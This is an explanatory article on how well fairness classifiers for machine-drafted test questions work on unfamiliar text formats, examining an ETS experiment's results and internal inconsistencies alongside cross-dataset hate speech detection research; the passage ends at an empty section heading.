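# How well fairness classifiers work on text formats they were not trained on

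## What a fairness classifier does and what a change of format means

A fairness classifier is a program that decides whether a piece of text would be unfair to some of its readers. Language models can draft test questions in bulk, and test makers can save human reviewers time by running the drafts through a classifier first. Developers tune the classifier on the kinds of text they have, such as short announcements. The test may later need other formats, such as conversations or emails, and the classifier may not work on them.

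The texts that such a filter should catch often look harmless. *Identifying Fairness Issues in Automatically Generated Testing Content* (Stowe, Longwill and colleagues, 2024) gives an example from the authors' work at Educational Testing Service (ETS), an American testing organisation. A question in an English proficiency test reads "You went to one of The Eras Tour shows, didn't you?", and the test taker must judge whether "Yes–I love Taylor Swift!" is a fitting response. The response fits, but only someone who knows that The Eras Tour was Swift's concert tour can tell, and some native speakers would probably get it wrong. In the repaired version, the question mentions only "the music concert" and the response praises the performance. This tests the same language skill without requiring test takers to have heard of the singer.

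### Why test makers call this unfair

ETS began reviewing its materials for fairness in the 1960s and made the reviews compulsory in 1980. In its guidelines, ETS (2022) calls a test fair if it is equally valid for the different groups who take it. A test is valid, roughly, if differences in scores come from differences in what it is supposed to measure, which testing specialists call the construct. The construct of an English proficiency test is the ability to communicate in English, which does not include knowledge of pop music.

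On this definition, a gap in scores between two groups does not prove that a test is unfair. ETS compares a test to a tape measure, which is not biased because it shows that adults are taller than children. Fairness depends on the cause of the gap. For example, a question meant to test multiplication might ask how many metres there are in 1.8 kilometres. If one group of test takers is less familiar with the metric system, the question is unfair to that group. If all groups know the metric system equally well, the question is fair, though still a poor measure of multiplication. If the test is meant to measure metric conversion, nothing is wrong with the question.

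A fairness issue is content in a test text that could lower some test takers' scores for reasons unrelated to the skill being tested. Stowe and colleagues sort these issues into two kinds, and a text can have both. A KSA (knowledge, skill and ability) issue arises when the text requires something the test is not meant to measure. The Eras Tour question has one, and so does a passage that says "hoagie" where "sandwich" would do, since "hoagie" is familiar only in some regions of the United States.

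An emotion issue arises when the text may upset or distract some test takers. In another of Stowe and colleagues' examples, one speaker asks whether the other has heard that Luis is in hospital, and the reply mentions his "bad case of Covid-19". A test taker with a sick relative may lose concentration, and the score then partly measures how well that person copes with distress. ETS's list of topics to avoid runs from abduction to witchcraft, with pandemics in between. A further list, of topics that need care, includes cruises and private swimming pools, because they can make people who could never afford them feel excluded. (ETS also warns against physical barriers such as hard-to-read fonts, which a program that receives only the words cannot detect.)

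A list of forbidden words cannot capture the ETS guidelines, which ETS describes as flexible, because much depends on degree and purpose. A sentence in which a cat kills a bird may be acceptable where a graphic description would not be. A math problem about the average speed of a car is fine, but one about the number of children who die in car accidents each year is not, unless the test requires it. Detailed symptoms of an illness are unsuitable for a school reading test but appropriate in a test for doctors. The right label therefore depends on the test as well as the text, and a classifier trained on one test's labels also learns the judgements made for that test.

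### Two other meanings of fairness

A fairness classifier is meant to catch more than a hate speech detector is. A hateful passage in a test would normally count as a fairness issue, because ETS tells its writers to avoid stereotypes and derogatory language. But the Taylor Swift question and Luis's illness are also fairness issues, and a hate speech detector isn't designed to flag them because neither attacks anybody. Research on hate speech is still useful here, mainly because there is so much more of it. *Web(er) of Hate* (Wang, Caines and Hutchings, 2025) surveyed 135 datasets of hateful or abusive text, whereas Stowe and colleagues had a single collection of 601 test texts.

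Fairness can also mean that a classifier treats groups of people equally. To test this for hate speech, Wang and Song (2026), in *Same Sentence, Different Construct*, filled each of 421 sentence templates with the names of seven groups in turn and gave the sentences to four large language models. All four had more than 95% balanced accuracy overall (the average of the accuracy on hateful and on harmless texts), but two missed hateful statements about women more often than the same statements about other groups, by 8.3 and 4.4 percentage points. The models often explained the statements they missed as personal dislike of an individual. *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* (2026) cites an older finding that models built on widely used datasets were up to twice as likely to label tweets in African American English offensive.

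ETS covers this problem in a separate chapter on artificial intelligence algorithms. A classifier for test texts could well have the same fault, such as catching references to American holidays but missing references to Indian ones. That fault concerns whose issues the classifier catches, while a change of format raises the more basic question of whether it still catches issues at all.

### The classifiers and their scores

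Stowe and colleagues compared three kinds of classifier. A fine-tuned encoder is a small pre-trained language model, such as BERT, that developers train further on labelled examples to separate texts with an issue from those without. A topic filter groups texts by subject and flags new texts that fall into groups people have marked as off limits. A prompted language model is a large general-purpose model (GPT-4 in their case) that receives written instructions and answers true or false. The instructions sometimes include a few labelled examples, which is called few-shot prompting.

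Three numbers measure how well any of these classifiers works. Suppose a test maker has 100 stimuli (the main texts that test questions are based on), and 20 of them have a fairness issue. The classifier flags 16 stimuli, and 12 of those have an issue.

- Precision is the share of flagged texts that are truly problematic: 12 out of 16, or 0.75.
- Recall is the share of problematic texts that the classifier flags: 12 out of 20, or 0.60.
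- F1 is the harmonic mean of the two, 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall), which comes to 0.67.

F1, the harmonic mean of precision and recall, stays close to the lower of the two. A classifier that flagged only one text, correctly, would have a precision of 1 and a recall of 0.05. The ordinary average of those is 0.53, but F1 is about 0.10. Plain accuracy would be even more misleading, because a program that never flagged anything would classify 80 of the 100 texts correctly.

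Low precision means too many false alarms, which narrow the range of subjects a test can cover, while low recall means missed issues, which may reach test takers. Stowe and colleagues think recall probably matters more, and they want a person to check the texts in either case.

### Four things that can change between training and use

When a classifier does worse on new texts, researchers often say that the "domain" has changed. *State-of-the-art generalisation research in NLP* (2022), a review of how researchers test language systems on unfamiliar data, notes that the term has no precise definition and can refer to topic, style or both. For a fairness classifier, it helps to distinguish four kinds of change because they need different remedies.

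**Format** is the structure of the text: how many speakers it has, whether they take turns, whether the words are in fields, and how it is laid out. **Topic** is what the text is about. The formats in a collection of texts can change while the topics stay nearly the same, and vice versa. In *Organize the Web*, Wettig, Lo and colleagues (2025) sorted web pages into 24 topics and, separately, into 24 formats such as tutorials and academic writing. On a scale from 0 (the two are unrelated) to 1 (each determines the other), the overlap between topic and format was about 0.10. They also used an algorithm to group the pages by their embeddings, the lists of numbers a language model uses to represent text. The groups matched topic much better than format, at 0.46 against 0.13.

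That is mildly encouraging for a topic filter, which relies on groups of this kind, so a mention of a hospital should be grouped in much the same way whether it appears in a talk or an email. It is weaker evidence about a fine-tuned encoder, because an encoder that learns from a few hundred labelled texts can pick up any feature that correlates with the labels, and some of those features may be specific to the format.

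The **base rate** is the share of texts that truly have an issue. It can change a classifier's scores even when its error rates stay the same. The classifier in the example above catches 60% of the problematic texts and wrongly flags 5% of the clean ones (4 out of 80). If half the texts have an issue, its F1 is 0.73. If only one in ten does, its F1 is 0.59, because there are more clean texts for it to wrongly flag. Anyone who compares F1 on an old format with F1 on a new one needs to know both base rates.

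Finally, the **labelling standard** can change. Of the 135 datasets that Wang and colleagues surveyed, 41 had their own definition, 71 borrowed one and 23 reported none. *xList-Hate* (2026) links such differences in definition to part of the drop in hate speech detectors' performance from one dataset to another. A detector can correctly apply the definition it was trained on and still score badly on a dataset labelled under a different one. The same could happen between tests, because ETS lets its clients decide some matters of taste, such as whether a school test may mention social dancing.

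Statisticians have a compact way to write this down. Let *x* be a text and *y* its label. The probability of meeting a given text with a given label is

p(x, y) = p(x) · p(y | x),

where p(x) describes which texts turn up and p(y | x) describes how people label a text once they have it. A new format or topic changes p(x). If people would still label each text as before, this is called covariate shift. A new labelling standard changes p(y | x), which is concept shift. When only the base rate moves, p(y) changes while p(x | y), the look of problematic texts and of clean ones, stays put.

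The phrase "label shift" can be confusing in this literature because papers use it differently. In *Learning Neural Models for Natural Language Processing* (2021) it means a change in the base rate, and in *State-of-the-art generalisation research in NLP* it means a change in how people label the same text.

In practice the changes tend to happen together. *State-of-the-art generalisation research in NLP* gives the example of "it doesn't run", which is a complaint in a software review and praise in a mascara review. In this example, changing the topic also changes the correct label, and changing the format can do the same.

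### One text in three formats

An invented announcement from a public library shows what a change of format looks like when little else changes. As a talk, one person says:

> Good morning, volunteers. The library's book sale starts the day after Thanksgiving. Paperbacks cost one dollar, and helpers should arrive at eight.

This has a KSA issue. A question about the month of the sale would test whether someone knows when Thanksgiving falls, and a test taker who has never lived in the United States may not. ETS lists holidays among the US-specific knowledge that a test should not require.

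The same information can be written as a conversation between two volunteers. A woman asks, "When does the library's book sale start?" and a man answers, "The day after Thanksgiving." She asks how much the paperbacks are, and he says, "One dollar, and helpers should arrive at eight." In the ETS data, a tag such as "(Woman)" or "(Man)" also comes before each turn.

The third version is an email, written the way ETS's generated emails look before anyone lays them out for the test taker:

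> from: ['Maria Ortiz, City Library'] to: ['Library volunteers'] body: ['The book sale starts the day after Thanksgiving. Paperbacks cost one dollar, and helpers should arrive at eight.'] subject: ['Book sale']

All three texts have the same topic, and a human reviewer would object to the same word in each, but the input to a classifier differs a good deal. The talk puts the sale and the holiday in one sentence. The conversation splits them between two speakers, so the man's answer means little without the woman's question. The email also has them in one sentence, but field names, brackets and quotation marks surround it, and the subject comes last.

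Changing only the format takes some care, even in this example. ETS's emails also have a date field. If the library's email were dated November 10, a reader who had never heard of Thanksgiving could guess that the sale was a few weeks away, and a lenient reviewer might let the text through.

Pham, Vu and colleagues (2026), in *UniGuard*, make the same separation for guardrail models, which are classifiers that check a language model's inputs and outputs for harmful content. They treat a request, a reply, a conversation and the log of an AI agent's actions as different "views" of one case. The differences they list between views include the number of turns, the amount of context and the way the text is written out, all of which could change in the library example. The list also includes the policy the classifier must apply, but a change of policy is closer to a change of labelling standard.

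There are four main views on how to make a classifier work on a new format. One is that small trained models are already good enough, and much cheaper to run than large ones. Another is that written rules carry over better than labelled examples, because a model trained on examples also learns the quirks of their format. Pham and colleagues hold a third view, that a classifier must be trained on the same case in many formats. The last view is that people must review every new format whatever the software does. Its supporters can cite *Automated item evaluation* (2026), in which a model built to predict which test questions would be rejected caught only 27% of those rejected over bias, sensitivity, fairness or accessibility.

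## The ETS experiment: trained on short passages, tested on conversations and letters

The most direct evidence on these four views comes from an experiment by Stowe and colleagues at ETS. They built classifiers using four kinds of test material and then tried them on two kinds they had held out. They presented the work in June 2024 at a workshop in Mexico City on language technology for education. Their large language model was GPT-4, which is now several generations old, so its scores are a poor guide to how a current model would perform. The experiment is still worth describing in detail because it tests how well fairness classifiers work on formats they were not trained on, and because the paper gives two different answers to that question.

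### The texts

The data consist of 601 stimuli that GPT models wrote for a large standardised test of English proficiency. ETS had rejected all of them, but only 118, about one in five, had a fairness issue. Each text has a yes-or-no fairness label, and further tags mark KSA and emotion issues.

Since the whole collection was rejected, the 483 texts without a fairness issue presumably had other faults. One of the paper's sample texts has a mistake that isn't unfair to anyone: a caller asks about a conference for journalists, but the schedule that follows is for a conference of small businesses. A classifier trained on this collection learns to tell unfair drafts from drafts that are bad in other ways. A test maker would also want it to let good drafts through, and its rate of false alarms on those could be higher or lower than the paper's figures suggest.

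The texts belong to six item types, or kinds of test task, each with its own text format. Stowe and colleagues give one sample of each type.

| Item type | What the sample text is | Kept out of training? |
|---|---|---|
| Read a Text Aloud | A house-hunting service introduces itself | No |
| Talks | A housing officer asks residents to fill in a survey | No |
| Text Completion | A gym advertises two membership deals | No |
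| Respond to Questions Using Information Provided | A caller asks about a conference, and its schedule follows | No |
| Conversations | Two colleagues discuss uneven pay rises | Yes (41 texts) |
| Respond to a Written Request | An airline emails a passenger to ask for feedback | Yes (25 texts) |

The first four types make up the remaining 535 texts. Most of these texts are a paragraph or so of continuous prose from one speaker or writer.

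The classifiers received every text as a plain string, without the layout that a test taker would see. The sample conversation begins like this:

> (Woman) Good morning, Alex. Have you reviewed the department's salary structure …

The man's reply follows on the same line, after a "(Man)" tag. Such tags are the only sign that the speaker has changed. The woman then says that the people promoted seem to be getting disproportionately large raises. The man answers "True" and promises to propose something more balanced at the next management meeting.

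The sample for Respond to a Written Request looks less like ordinary prose. With most of the contents left out, it has this shape:

> date: ['January 8'] signature_line: [ … ] from: [ … ] to: [ … ] body: [ … ] subject: [ … ]

The sign-off comes before the message, and the subject line comes after it. The sender's name and job title appear twice, once in the signature and once in the "from" field. The message is three short sentences that thank the passenger and ask what the airline could do better during the flight. Nearly half of the words in the string are outside the message.

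The classifiers' training texts did share some features with these formats, however. The conference text, which belongs to a type used for training, starts with a speaker label ("N:") and gives the schedule as bracketed lists named "Header" and "Event table". But training on such texts did not expose a classifier to emails or to two people taking turns.

### How the researchers divided the texts

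Stowe and colleagues set aside 48 texts of the four familiar types as a validation set, which they used to choose the best version of each method, and another 48 as the in-domain test set. Half the texts in each set had a fairness issue. All 66 conversations and written requests went into the out-of-domain test set. That left 439 texts for training, of which only about 55 had an issue.

The same fairness guidelines applied to every item type, so the labelling standard was meant to stay constant. The base rate, however, was half in the in-domain set and roughly a quarter in the out-of-domain set, and a lower base rate by itself tends to lower F1.

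The experiment also did not control for topic, because the researchers held out whole item types rather than rewriting the same texts in a new format. If emails from airlines tend to raise different issues from talks about housing, the measured effect of changing format includes the effect of that difference.

### The methods

The researchers compared six approaches:

- Fine-tuned encoders: two sizes of BERT, and its later variants RoBERTa and DeBERTa.
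- Topic filters, with the forbidden topics taken either from the data or from the ETS guidelines.
- GPT-4 with a prompt alone.
- A prompt with examples (few-shot prompting), which adds three texts with an issue and three without, each with a brief explanation of its label.
- A self-corrected prompt, in which GPT-4 revises the instruction after it misjudges a training text.
- A self-corrected prompt with examples.

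The researchers wrote five prompts and used three in the final tests. The generic prompt is a request of a few lines for text that is fair, unbiased and free of negative emotion. The guideline prompt condenses the ETS rules into eight points. The data-driven prompt lists things that had caused trouble in the researchers' own data, such as golf, Fahrenheit and housing shortages.

### The scores

The appendix of the paper reports precision, recall and F1 for 18 combinations of method and settings. The table below gives twelve of them.

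| Method | Precision, in-domain | Precision, out-of-domain | Recall, in-domain | Recall, out-of-domain | F1, in-domain | F1, out-of-domain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-base | 1.00 | 0.75 | 0.29 | 0.20 | 0.45 | 0.32 |
| BERT-large | 0.91 | 0.00 | 0.42 | 0.00 | 0.57 | 0.00 |
| RoBERTa-large | 0.90 | 0.67 | 0.38 | 0.13 | 0.53 | 0.22 |
| DeBERTa-base | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.42 | 0.13 | 0.58 | 0.24 |
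| Topic filter, topics from data | 0.64 | 0.57 | 0.29 | 0.27 | 0.40 | 0.36 |
| Topic filter, topics from guidelines | 0.71 | 0.14 | 0.21 | 0.07 | 0.32 | 0.09 |
| Data-driven prompt alone | 0.72 | 0.47 | 0.54 | 0.47 | 0.62 | 0.47 |
| Data-driven prompt, examples | 0.80 | 1.00 | 0.67 | 0.33 | 0.73 | 0.50 |
| Data-driven prompt, self-corrected | 0.82 | 0.56 | 0.38 | 0.33 | 0.51 | 0.42 |
| Data-driven prompt, self-corrected, examples | 0.85 | 0.67 | 0.71 | 0.13 | 0.77 | 0.22 |
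| Guideline prompt, self-corrected | 0.64 | 0.50 | 0.29 | 0.47 | 0.40 | 0.48 |
| Generic prompt, self-corrected, examples | 0.75 | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.07 | 0.60 | 0.13 |

The data-driven prompt with self-correction and examples did best on familiar formats but badly on new ones. It caught 71% of the problematic texts in the in-domain set and 13% in the out-of-domain set. The different base rates cannot explain this drop, because these figures are recall, which depends only on the problematic texts.

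Without self-correction, the same prompt with the same number of examples had the highest F1 of all on the new formats, at 0.50. Its recall was 0.33, against 0.13 with self-correction, but the out-of-domain set has only about 15 problematic texts, so the difference comes to three texts. That is not enough to conclude that self-correction ties a prompt too closely to the formats it was corrected on.

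On both test sets, the encoders flagged few texts, but those they flagged were usually problematic. On the new formats, DeBERTa had no false positives but missed 87% of the problematic texts, and BERT-large missed all of them.

The encoders' scores began to fall before the format changed. DeBERTa had an F1 of 0.77 on the validation set but 0.58 on the in-domain test set, although both sets contain the same item types. Stowe and colleagues suspect that it overfitted, meaning it learned peculiarities of the texts it was developed on. The best prompt fell only from 0.82 to 0.77 between those sets, and nearly all of its decline came with the new formats.

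F1 was lower on the new formats for 15 of the 18 combinations. It rose for the guideline prompt alone (0.31 to 0.35) and for the self-corrected versions of the generic prompt (0.40 to 0.42) and the guideline prompt (0.40 to 0.48). None of these prompts contained labelled examples. The gains were small and all three methods started from low scores, though F1 rose despite a lower base rate.

Leaving aside one misprint, no method caught more than 47% of the problematic texts in the new formats, so a test maker who relied on any one of these classifiers to screen conversations and emails would have missed more than half of the problematic ones.

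### What the researchers concluded

Stowe and colleagues recommend the data-driven prompt with self-correction and examples for familiar item types, if the test maker has the data and expertise to write it. For new item types, they are more impressed by the small models. In the abstract, they call the performance of BERT-based and topic-based models on out-of-domain data "competitive". In the body of the paper, they say small encoders have significant value for anyone who wants a cheap system that covers many domains, and they note that the topic filter does almost as well without training a model.

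The researchers also conclude that short, general instructions carry over better than the data-driven prompt, which they consider too specific to their dataset. This is unsurprising, since the prompt lists items as specific as golf and Fahrenheit.

The researchers are much less hopeful in their section on limitations. They describe the results on new item types as "significantly reduced", even though the labels followed the same guidelines, and take this as evidence that their methods "work only for the specific contexts in which they are trained and developed".

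These statements are compatible because "competitive" only compares methods with each other. A small model can nearly match the best method on a new format if the best method also performs poorly. But a reader who sees only the abstract could easily conclude that a small model is a safe choice for new formats, which the limitations section contradicts.

The researchers suggest using the classifiers to remove obviously offensive drafts before human review, or to point reviewers to passages that may be harmful.

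### Where the paper disagrees with itself

The larger problem is that the best method on the new formats differs between the body of the paper and its appendix. In the body, the generic prompt with self-correction and examples has the highest F1, at 0.462. In the appendix, that method scores only 0.13, and the data-driven prompt with examples is highest, at 0.50.

The appendix also supports small models less than the body does. In the body, RoBERTa-base comes within 0.04 of the winner, which would put it at about 0.42. The appendix has no row for RoBERTa-base, but it lists RoBERTa-large with an F1 of 0.22. The best encoder in the appendix is BERT-base at 0.32, well behind the leading prompts. The topic filter based on the data scores 0.36, higher than any encoder there, whereas in the body it comes slightly behind RoBERTa-base.

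The claims about prompts fare no better. These are the appendix's F1 scores on the new formats for all three prompts:

| Prompt | Alone | With examples | Self-corrected | Self-corrected, with examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Generic | 0.00 | 0.13 | 0.42 | 0.13 |
| Guideline | 0.35 | 0.21 | 0.48 | 0.11 |
| Data-driven | 0.47 | 0.50 | 0.42 | 0.22 |

In the body of the paper, Stowe and colleagues write that the generic and guideline prompts both outperformed the data-driven prompt on out-of-domain data, but in the appendix the data-driven prompt leads in three of the four columns. In the fourth, it ties with the generic prompt, behind the guideline prompt. They also write that combining self-correction with examples worked best on both test sets, but in the appendix this combination did worse than self-correction alone on out-of-domain data for every prompt.

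Several smaller inconsistencies are easier to clear up or to live with:

- The appendix gives the generic prompt with examples an out-of-domain precision of 1.00, a recall of 0.67 and an F1 of 0.13. A recall of 0.67 would make F1 0.80. The recall must be a misprint for 0.07, which does give 0.13.
- DeBERTa's F1 on the new formats is 0.20 in the body and 0.24 in the appendix. The best prompt without examples or self-correction has an in-domain F1 of 0.60 in the body and 0.62 in the appendix.
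- The best in-domain F1 is 0.79 in the abstract, but 0.773 and 0.77 elsewhere. The last two are the same number rounded differently.
- The body credits DeBERTa with catching 75% of KSA issues. The accompanying table has that figure under emotion issues, and 8% under KSA issues.
- The same table gives BERT-large a recall of zero for both kinds of issue across the two test sets, although the appendix has it catching 42% of the problematic in-domain texts.
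- In one place the data-driven prompt comes from observations of the training data, and in another from the validation data. If the second is right, the prompt's validation scores are too flattering, but its test scores are not affected.
- The paper gives the size of the dataset as both 601 and 620 texts, and the number of item types as both six and seven.

The paper's revisions may explain some of this. In the abstract of the first preprint, dated 23 April 2024, Stowe and colleagues reported 621 texts and a best F1 of .791. The revised abstract of 1 May has 601 texts and 0.79. This is only a guess, but if the researchers dropped a seventh item type with about 20 texts between drafts, that would account for both pairs of numbers, and some scores in the body could be left over from the larger dataset.

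The appendix figures are probably more reliable than those in the body. Apart from the misprint, the precision and recall in each appendix row produce the F1 printed beside them, to within rounding. The body doesn't give precision and recall, so readers can't check its figures this way. The appendix figures provide weaker support for two of the paper's conclusions, that small encoders nearly match the best prompts on new formats and that general prompts carry over better than specific ones.

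The body and the appendix show a problem of similar size. The highest F1 on the new formats is 0.46 in one and 0.50 in the other, compared with 0.77 or a little more on familiar formats. But their results favor different methods for a test maker to choose, and with so few problematic texts, that choice would have been hard to settle even if every number matched.

### Corrections and later work

The ACL Anthology, the main archive of computational linguistics papers, lists two versions of the published paper. The abstract there still gives 601 texts and a best F1 of 0.79, which differs from the appendix's 0.77. Stowe and colleagues released their data and code. Anyone with the texts and labels could retrain the encoders and check whether RoBERTa's F1 on the new formats is closer to 0.42 or 0.22.

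Nobody seems to have published such a check, or a rerun of the experiment with newer language models. A rerun would be useful because the prompted methods depend heavily on the model used. GPT-4 with the generic prompt alone caught 4% of the problematic in-domain texts and none of the out-of-domain ones. The researchers' explanation is that most of these issues would not count as problems outside a test. A newer model might perform better with the same short prompt, which could reduce or eliminate the advantage of longer prompts and examples.

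In the nearest later study, *Automated item evaluation* (August 2026), models predict whether a test question will be rejected for any reason, from fairness problems to poor statistics in trials with test takers. A model given both the question text and critiques written by a language model detected 33 percentage points more of the questions with content problems than a model given the text alone. Even with the critiques, the model detected 27% of fairness-related rejections. Of the questions in that group, 91% came from English language arts. Newer methods can therefore still miss most fairness problems in test questions, but the study does not show how much of that difficulty comes from a change of format.

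## The view that small trained models are good enough for new formats

The first argument for small models is that they cost little to run. BERT-base has about 110 million parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) and can run on an ordinary office computer, so a test maker can screen thousands of drafts for almost nothing. The drafts also stay on the test maker's own machines, which matters because live test questions have to be kept secret. Stowe and colleagues could release their dataset only because ETS had rejected every text in it, and they ran their GPT-4 prompts through an outside service. If small models also catch about as many issues in a new format as GPT-4 does, as the body of their paper suggests, there is little reason to pay for anything larger.

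The encoders score lower in the appendix to the same paper. But the way small models work gives some reason to expect them to generalize to new formats.

### How an encoder reaches a decision

An encoder splits a text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and adds a marker at the start. It represents each token as a list of numbers, 768 of them in BERT-base, and passes these lists through a stack of layers. Each layer updates every token's list using the lists of the other tokens, so "bank" ends up with different numbers next to "river" than next to "loan". After the last layer, the list for the opening marker serves as a summary of the whole text. In the simplest design, a linear classifier turns that summary into a probability:

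p = 1 / (1 + e^−(w · h + b))

Here *h* is the summary, *w* is a list of weights (one for each number in *h*), and *b* is a constant. If *p* is above 0.5, the classifier flags the text.

Fine-tuning starts with random values for *w*. For each labelled text, the training program compares *p* with the correct label and slightly adjusts *w*, *b* and the encoder's parameters to reduce the error. Stowe and colleagues generally got the best results from two to four passes through the training texts.

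The encoder's training labels come without reasons, so a quirk of punctuation can influence *p* as easily as the word "disease" can. Only about one in eight of the ETS training texts had an issue, so an encoder could make few errors in training by rarely flagging anything. This probably contributes to the encoders' high precision and low recall. A test maker could lower the threshold of 0.5 to catch more issues, but this would also produce more false alarms.

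### How a topic filter reaches a decision

Stowe and colleagues built their topic filter with BERTopic, a program that sorts texts by subject. It works in four steps:

1. A small encoder converts each training text into an embedding. Texts with similar meanings get similar embeddings.
2. BERTopic groups similar embeddings into clusters and describes each cluster by its most important words.
3. A person reads the descriptions of all clusters with at least five texts and marks each one as acceptable or restricted.
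4. The filter computes the embedding of a new text and finds the nearest cluster. If that cluster is restricted, the filter flags the text.

A topic signal could survive a change of format because the words still reflect the subject matter. Clusters of embeddings also mostly follow topic, as Wettig and colleagues found for web pages. The ETS results fit this explanation. The filter built from the training texts caught 29% of the problematic texts in familiar formats (7 of 24) and 27% of those in new formats (4 of 15).

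The filter hardly got worse, but it caught little to begin with. It assigns each text to a single cluster, so a conversation about weekend plans that mentions a hospital once will probably be grouped with texts about leisure. An unusual issue may never form a cluster of five texts. A second version, which took its clusters from the ETS guidelines instead of the training texts, caught only 1 of the 15.

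### Upsetting content and unfamiliar content

The small models' main weakness shows up when Stowe and colleagues separate the two kinds of fairness issue. These are the shares that each method caught across both test sets:

| Method | Emotion issues | KSA issues |
|---|---|---|
| BERT-base | 0.57 | 0.07 |
| BERT-large | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| RoBERTa-base | 0.56 | 0.06 |
| DeBERTa-base | 0.75 | 0.08 |
| Topic filter, topics from data | 0.59 | 0.26 |
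| Topic filter, topics from guidelines | 0.06 | 0.20 |
| Data-driven prompt alone | 0.50 | 0.47 |

Apart from BERT-large, the encoders caught more than half of the emotion issues and almost none of the KSA issues. (This pattern also suggests that the table, and not the paper's text, puts DeBERTa's 0.75 under the right kind of issue.)

The most likely explanation is that encoders rely on alarming words. Upsetting texts share a vocabulary of illness, accidents and danger, which an encoder can learn from a few dozen examples. KSA issues have no such vocabulary. "Thanksgiving", "golf" and "hoagie" are pleasant words with nothing in common except that some test takers don't know them, so training on one does little to help an encoder recognize the next. This explanation is an inference, because Stowe and colleagues did not report which words drove their encoders' decisions, but it matches research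 on hate speech detectors. *xList-Hate* cites evidence that these detectors rely too heavily on hateful keywords, even when those words do not determine whether a text is hateful. *Causality Guided Representation Learning for Cross-Style Hate Speech Detection* (2025) describes the opposite error, in which detectors that rely on particular slurs miss hatred expressed in other words.

The exact figures in the table are somewhat doubtful. The encoders' KSA scores of 0.06, 0.07 and 0.08 cannot all be shares of the same set of texts unless that set has more than 60 KSA issues, and the two test sets have only 39 problematic texts between them. The 0.75 for emotion issues is also hard to reconcile with the appendix, where DeBERTa catches 12 problematic texts of all kinds. Those 12 could include 75% of the emotion issues only if there were at most 16, and the proportions in the full dataset suggest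 about 21. The gap between the two kinds of issue is large enough that it would probably remain if these errors were corrected.

If it does, it changes how to read the encoders' poor results on new formats. In the four item types used for training, 69 of the 103 problematic texts have an emotion issue. In the conversations and written requests, only 5 of the 15 do, while 11 have a KSA issue. If an encoder caught only emotion issues, and caught them equally well in every format, its recall would roughly halve on the new formats. DeBERTa's recall fell from 0.42 to 0.13, so it caught two of the 15 texts, and a halving would have meant about three. BERT-base lost less than half. The encoders may have done poorly on conversations and emails largely because most of the problematic ones have KSA issues, which the encoders hardly caught in any format.

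This is some comfort on the question of format, but a model that misses nearly all KSA issues isn't good enough for any format.

### The longer record in hate speech detection

Researchers have tested hate speech detectors on unfamiliar data for much longer. In *Towards generalisable hate speech detection*, Yin and Zubiaga (2021) reviewed about a dozen studies that trained detectors on one dataset and tested them on another. Neural networks from before BERT lost around 30 points or more in macro F1, the average of the F1 scores for hateful and harmless texts. BERT lost between 2 and 30 points, depending on which of four datasets researchers paired. Yin and Zubiaga warn against ranking models on this evidence, since the studies had few datasets in common. They attribute the losses to differences between datasets in search terms, topics, definitions and platforms.

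In *Large-Scale Hate Speech Detection with Cross-Domain Transfer* (2022), Toraman, Şahinuç and Yilmaz isolated the effect of topic. They collected 100,000 English tweets, 20,000 each on religion, gender, race, politics and sports, and had one pool of annotators label them all as hateful, offensive or normal. They then trained BERT on one topic, tested it on another, and divided its score by the score of a BERT trained on the tested topic. The ratio averaged 96%. This somewhat overstates how well the models transferred, because the score weights each class by its size and only 7% of the tweets were hateful. Still, changing the topic lowered performance only a little when the format and the labelling standard stayed the same.

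Performance fell much more when more than the topic changed. Toraman and colleagues also tested HateBERT, an encoder that other researchers had trained on abusive Reddit messages. Its F1 on the tweets was 0.485, and rose to 0.865 after further training on them. Toraman and colleagues suspect that the move from Reddit to Twitter caused the low initial score, though the labels may also have differed.

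In one example from the error analysis, a gambler who had lost 500 dollars on Korean baseball and Costa Rican soccer ended his tweet with "I hate my life". The word "hate" led BERT to label the tweet hate speech, but a much simpler model that only counts words classified it correctly.

Models trained on general hate speech also have trouble detecting one particular kind. Bourgeade, Chiril and colleagues (2023), in *What Did You Learn To Hate?*, trained RoBERTa on sexist tweets and got a macro F1 of 87 on other tweets from the same dataset. When they trained it on general hate speech instead, it scored about 51 on those tweets. *A Dataset for Misogyny Detection in Polish Social Media* (2026) reports a substantial drop of the same kind for Polish encoders. They did considerably better after training on examples of misogyny, so the texts were not simply too difficult for small models.

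One remedy is to train on many datasets. In *Robust Hate Speech Detection in Social Media*, Antypas and Camacho-Collados (2023) combined 13 of them, totaling 83,230 tweets. Their best encoder averaged 70.7 macro F1 when trained on the whole collection and 61.0 when trained on the best single dataset. It still averaged 64.0 when trained on a mixed sample no larger than that dataset (about 1,150 tweets), though the researchers also balanced hateful and harmless tweets in this sample, which may have helped.

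These averages do not show how well the encoder would work on a new source, because the combined training data included tweets from every dataset in the average. Antypas and Camacho-Collados collected a separate set of 171 tweets to test this. The encoder scored 59.3 after training on one dataset, 63.7 after training on the combined data, and 70.6 after training on the small balanced mixture. The test set had only 20 hateful tweets, so this ranking could be due to chance. Still, a test maker with a few hundred labelled texts might benefit from spreading them over many item types and balancing the labels.

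These experiments tested differences between datasets more than differences between formats. Most of the texts were tweets or other short posts, and none of the researchers rewrote the same content as a conversation or an email. The experiments do show that a good score on familiar data is a poor guide to the score on other data.

### Results from 2025 and 2026

Newer work has reduced the drop, mostly by using larger models. Cheremetiev, Ngo and colleagues (2025), in *Specializing General-purpose LLM Embeddings for Implicit Hate Speech Detection across Datasets*, studied hate speech that avoids explicit slurs. Earlier methods built on BERT and RoBERTa had scored about 78 to 81 on the dataset they were trained on, a collection of tweets from American extremist groups, and mostly between 55 and 65 on other datasets. Cheremetiev and colleagues fine-tuned newer embedding models on the same tweets.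 On the tweet dataset, a model with 560 million parameters scored 79.6 and one with 7 billion scored 81.2. On a dataset with examples written to fool a classifier, the smaller model fell to 58.9 and the larger only to 72.6.

A test maker can still run a model with 7 billion parameters on its own hardware and so keep its material secret, but the model is about 60 times the size of BERT-base. It also had a weakness similar to the encoders' trouble with KSA issues, since some of the hateful tweets it missed took background knowledge to recognize, such as what the "alt-right" is.

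Small encoders have had some success too. *PersonaHate* (2026) describes encoders trained on hate speech that a language model wrote from the viewpoint of different personas. The best of them had an F1 above 70% on three of four benchmarks, even though the benchmarks used different labelling schemes. A test maker could similarly generate unfair emails and conversations for training, though somebody would have to check that they were unfair in the intended way. But in *xList-Hate* (February 2026), fine-tuned models typically did best on the dataset they were trained on and were less robust on others than a checklist of written questions.

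### How much depends on chance

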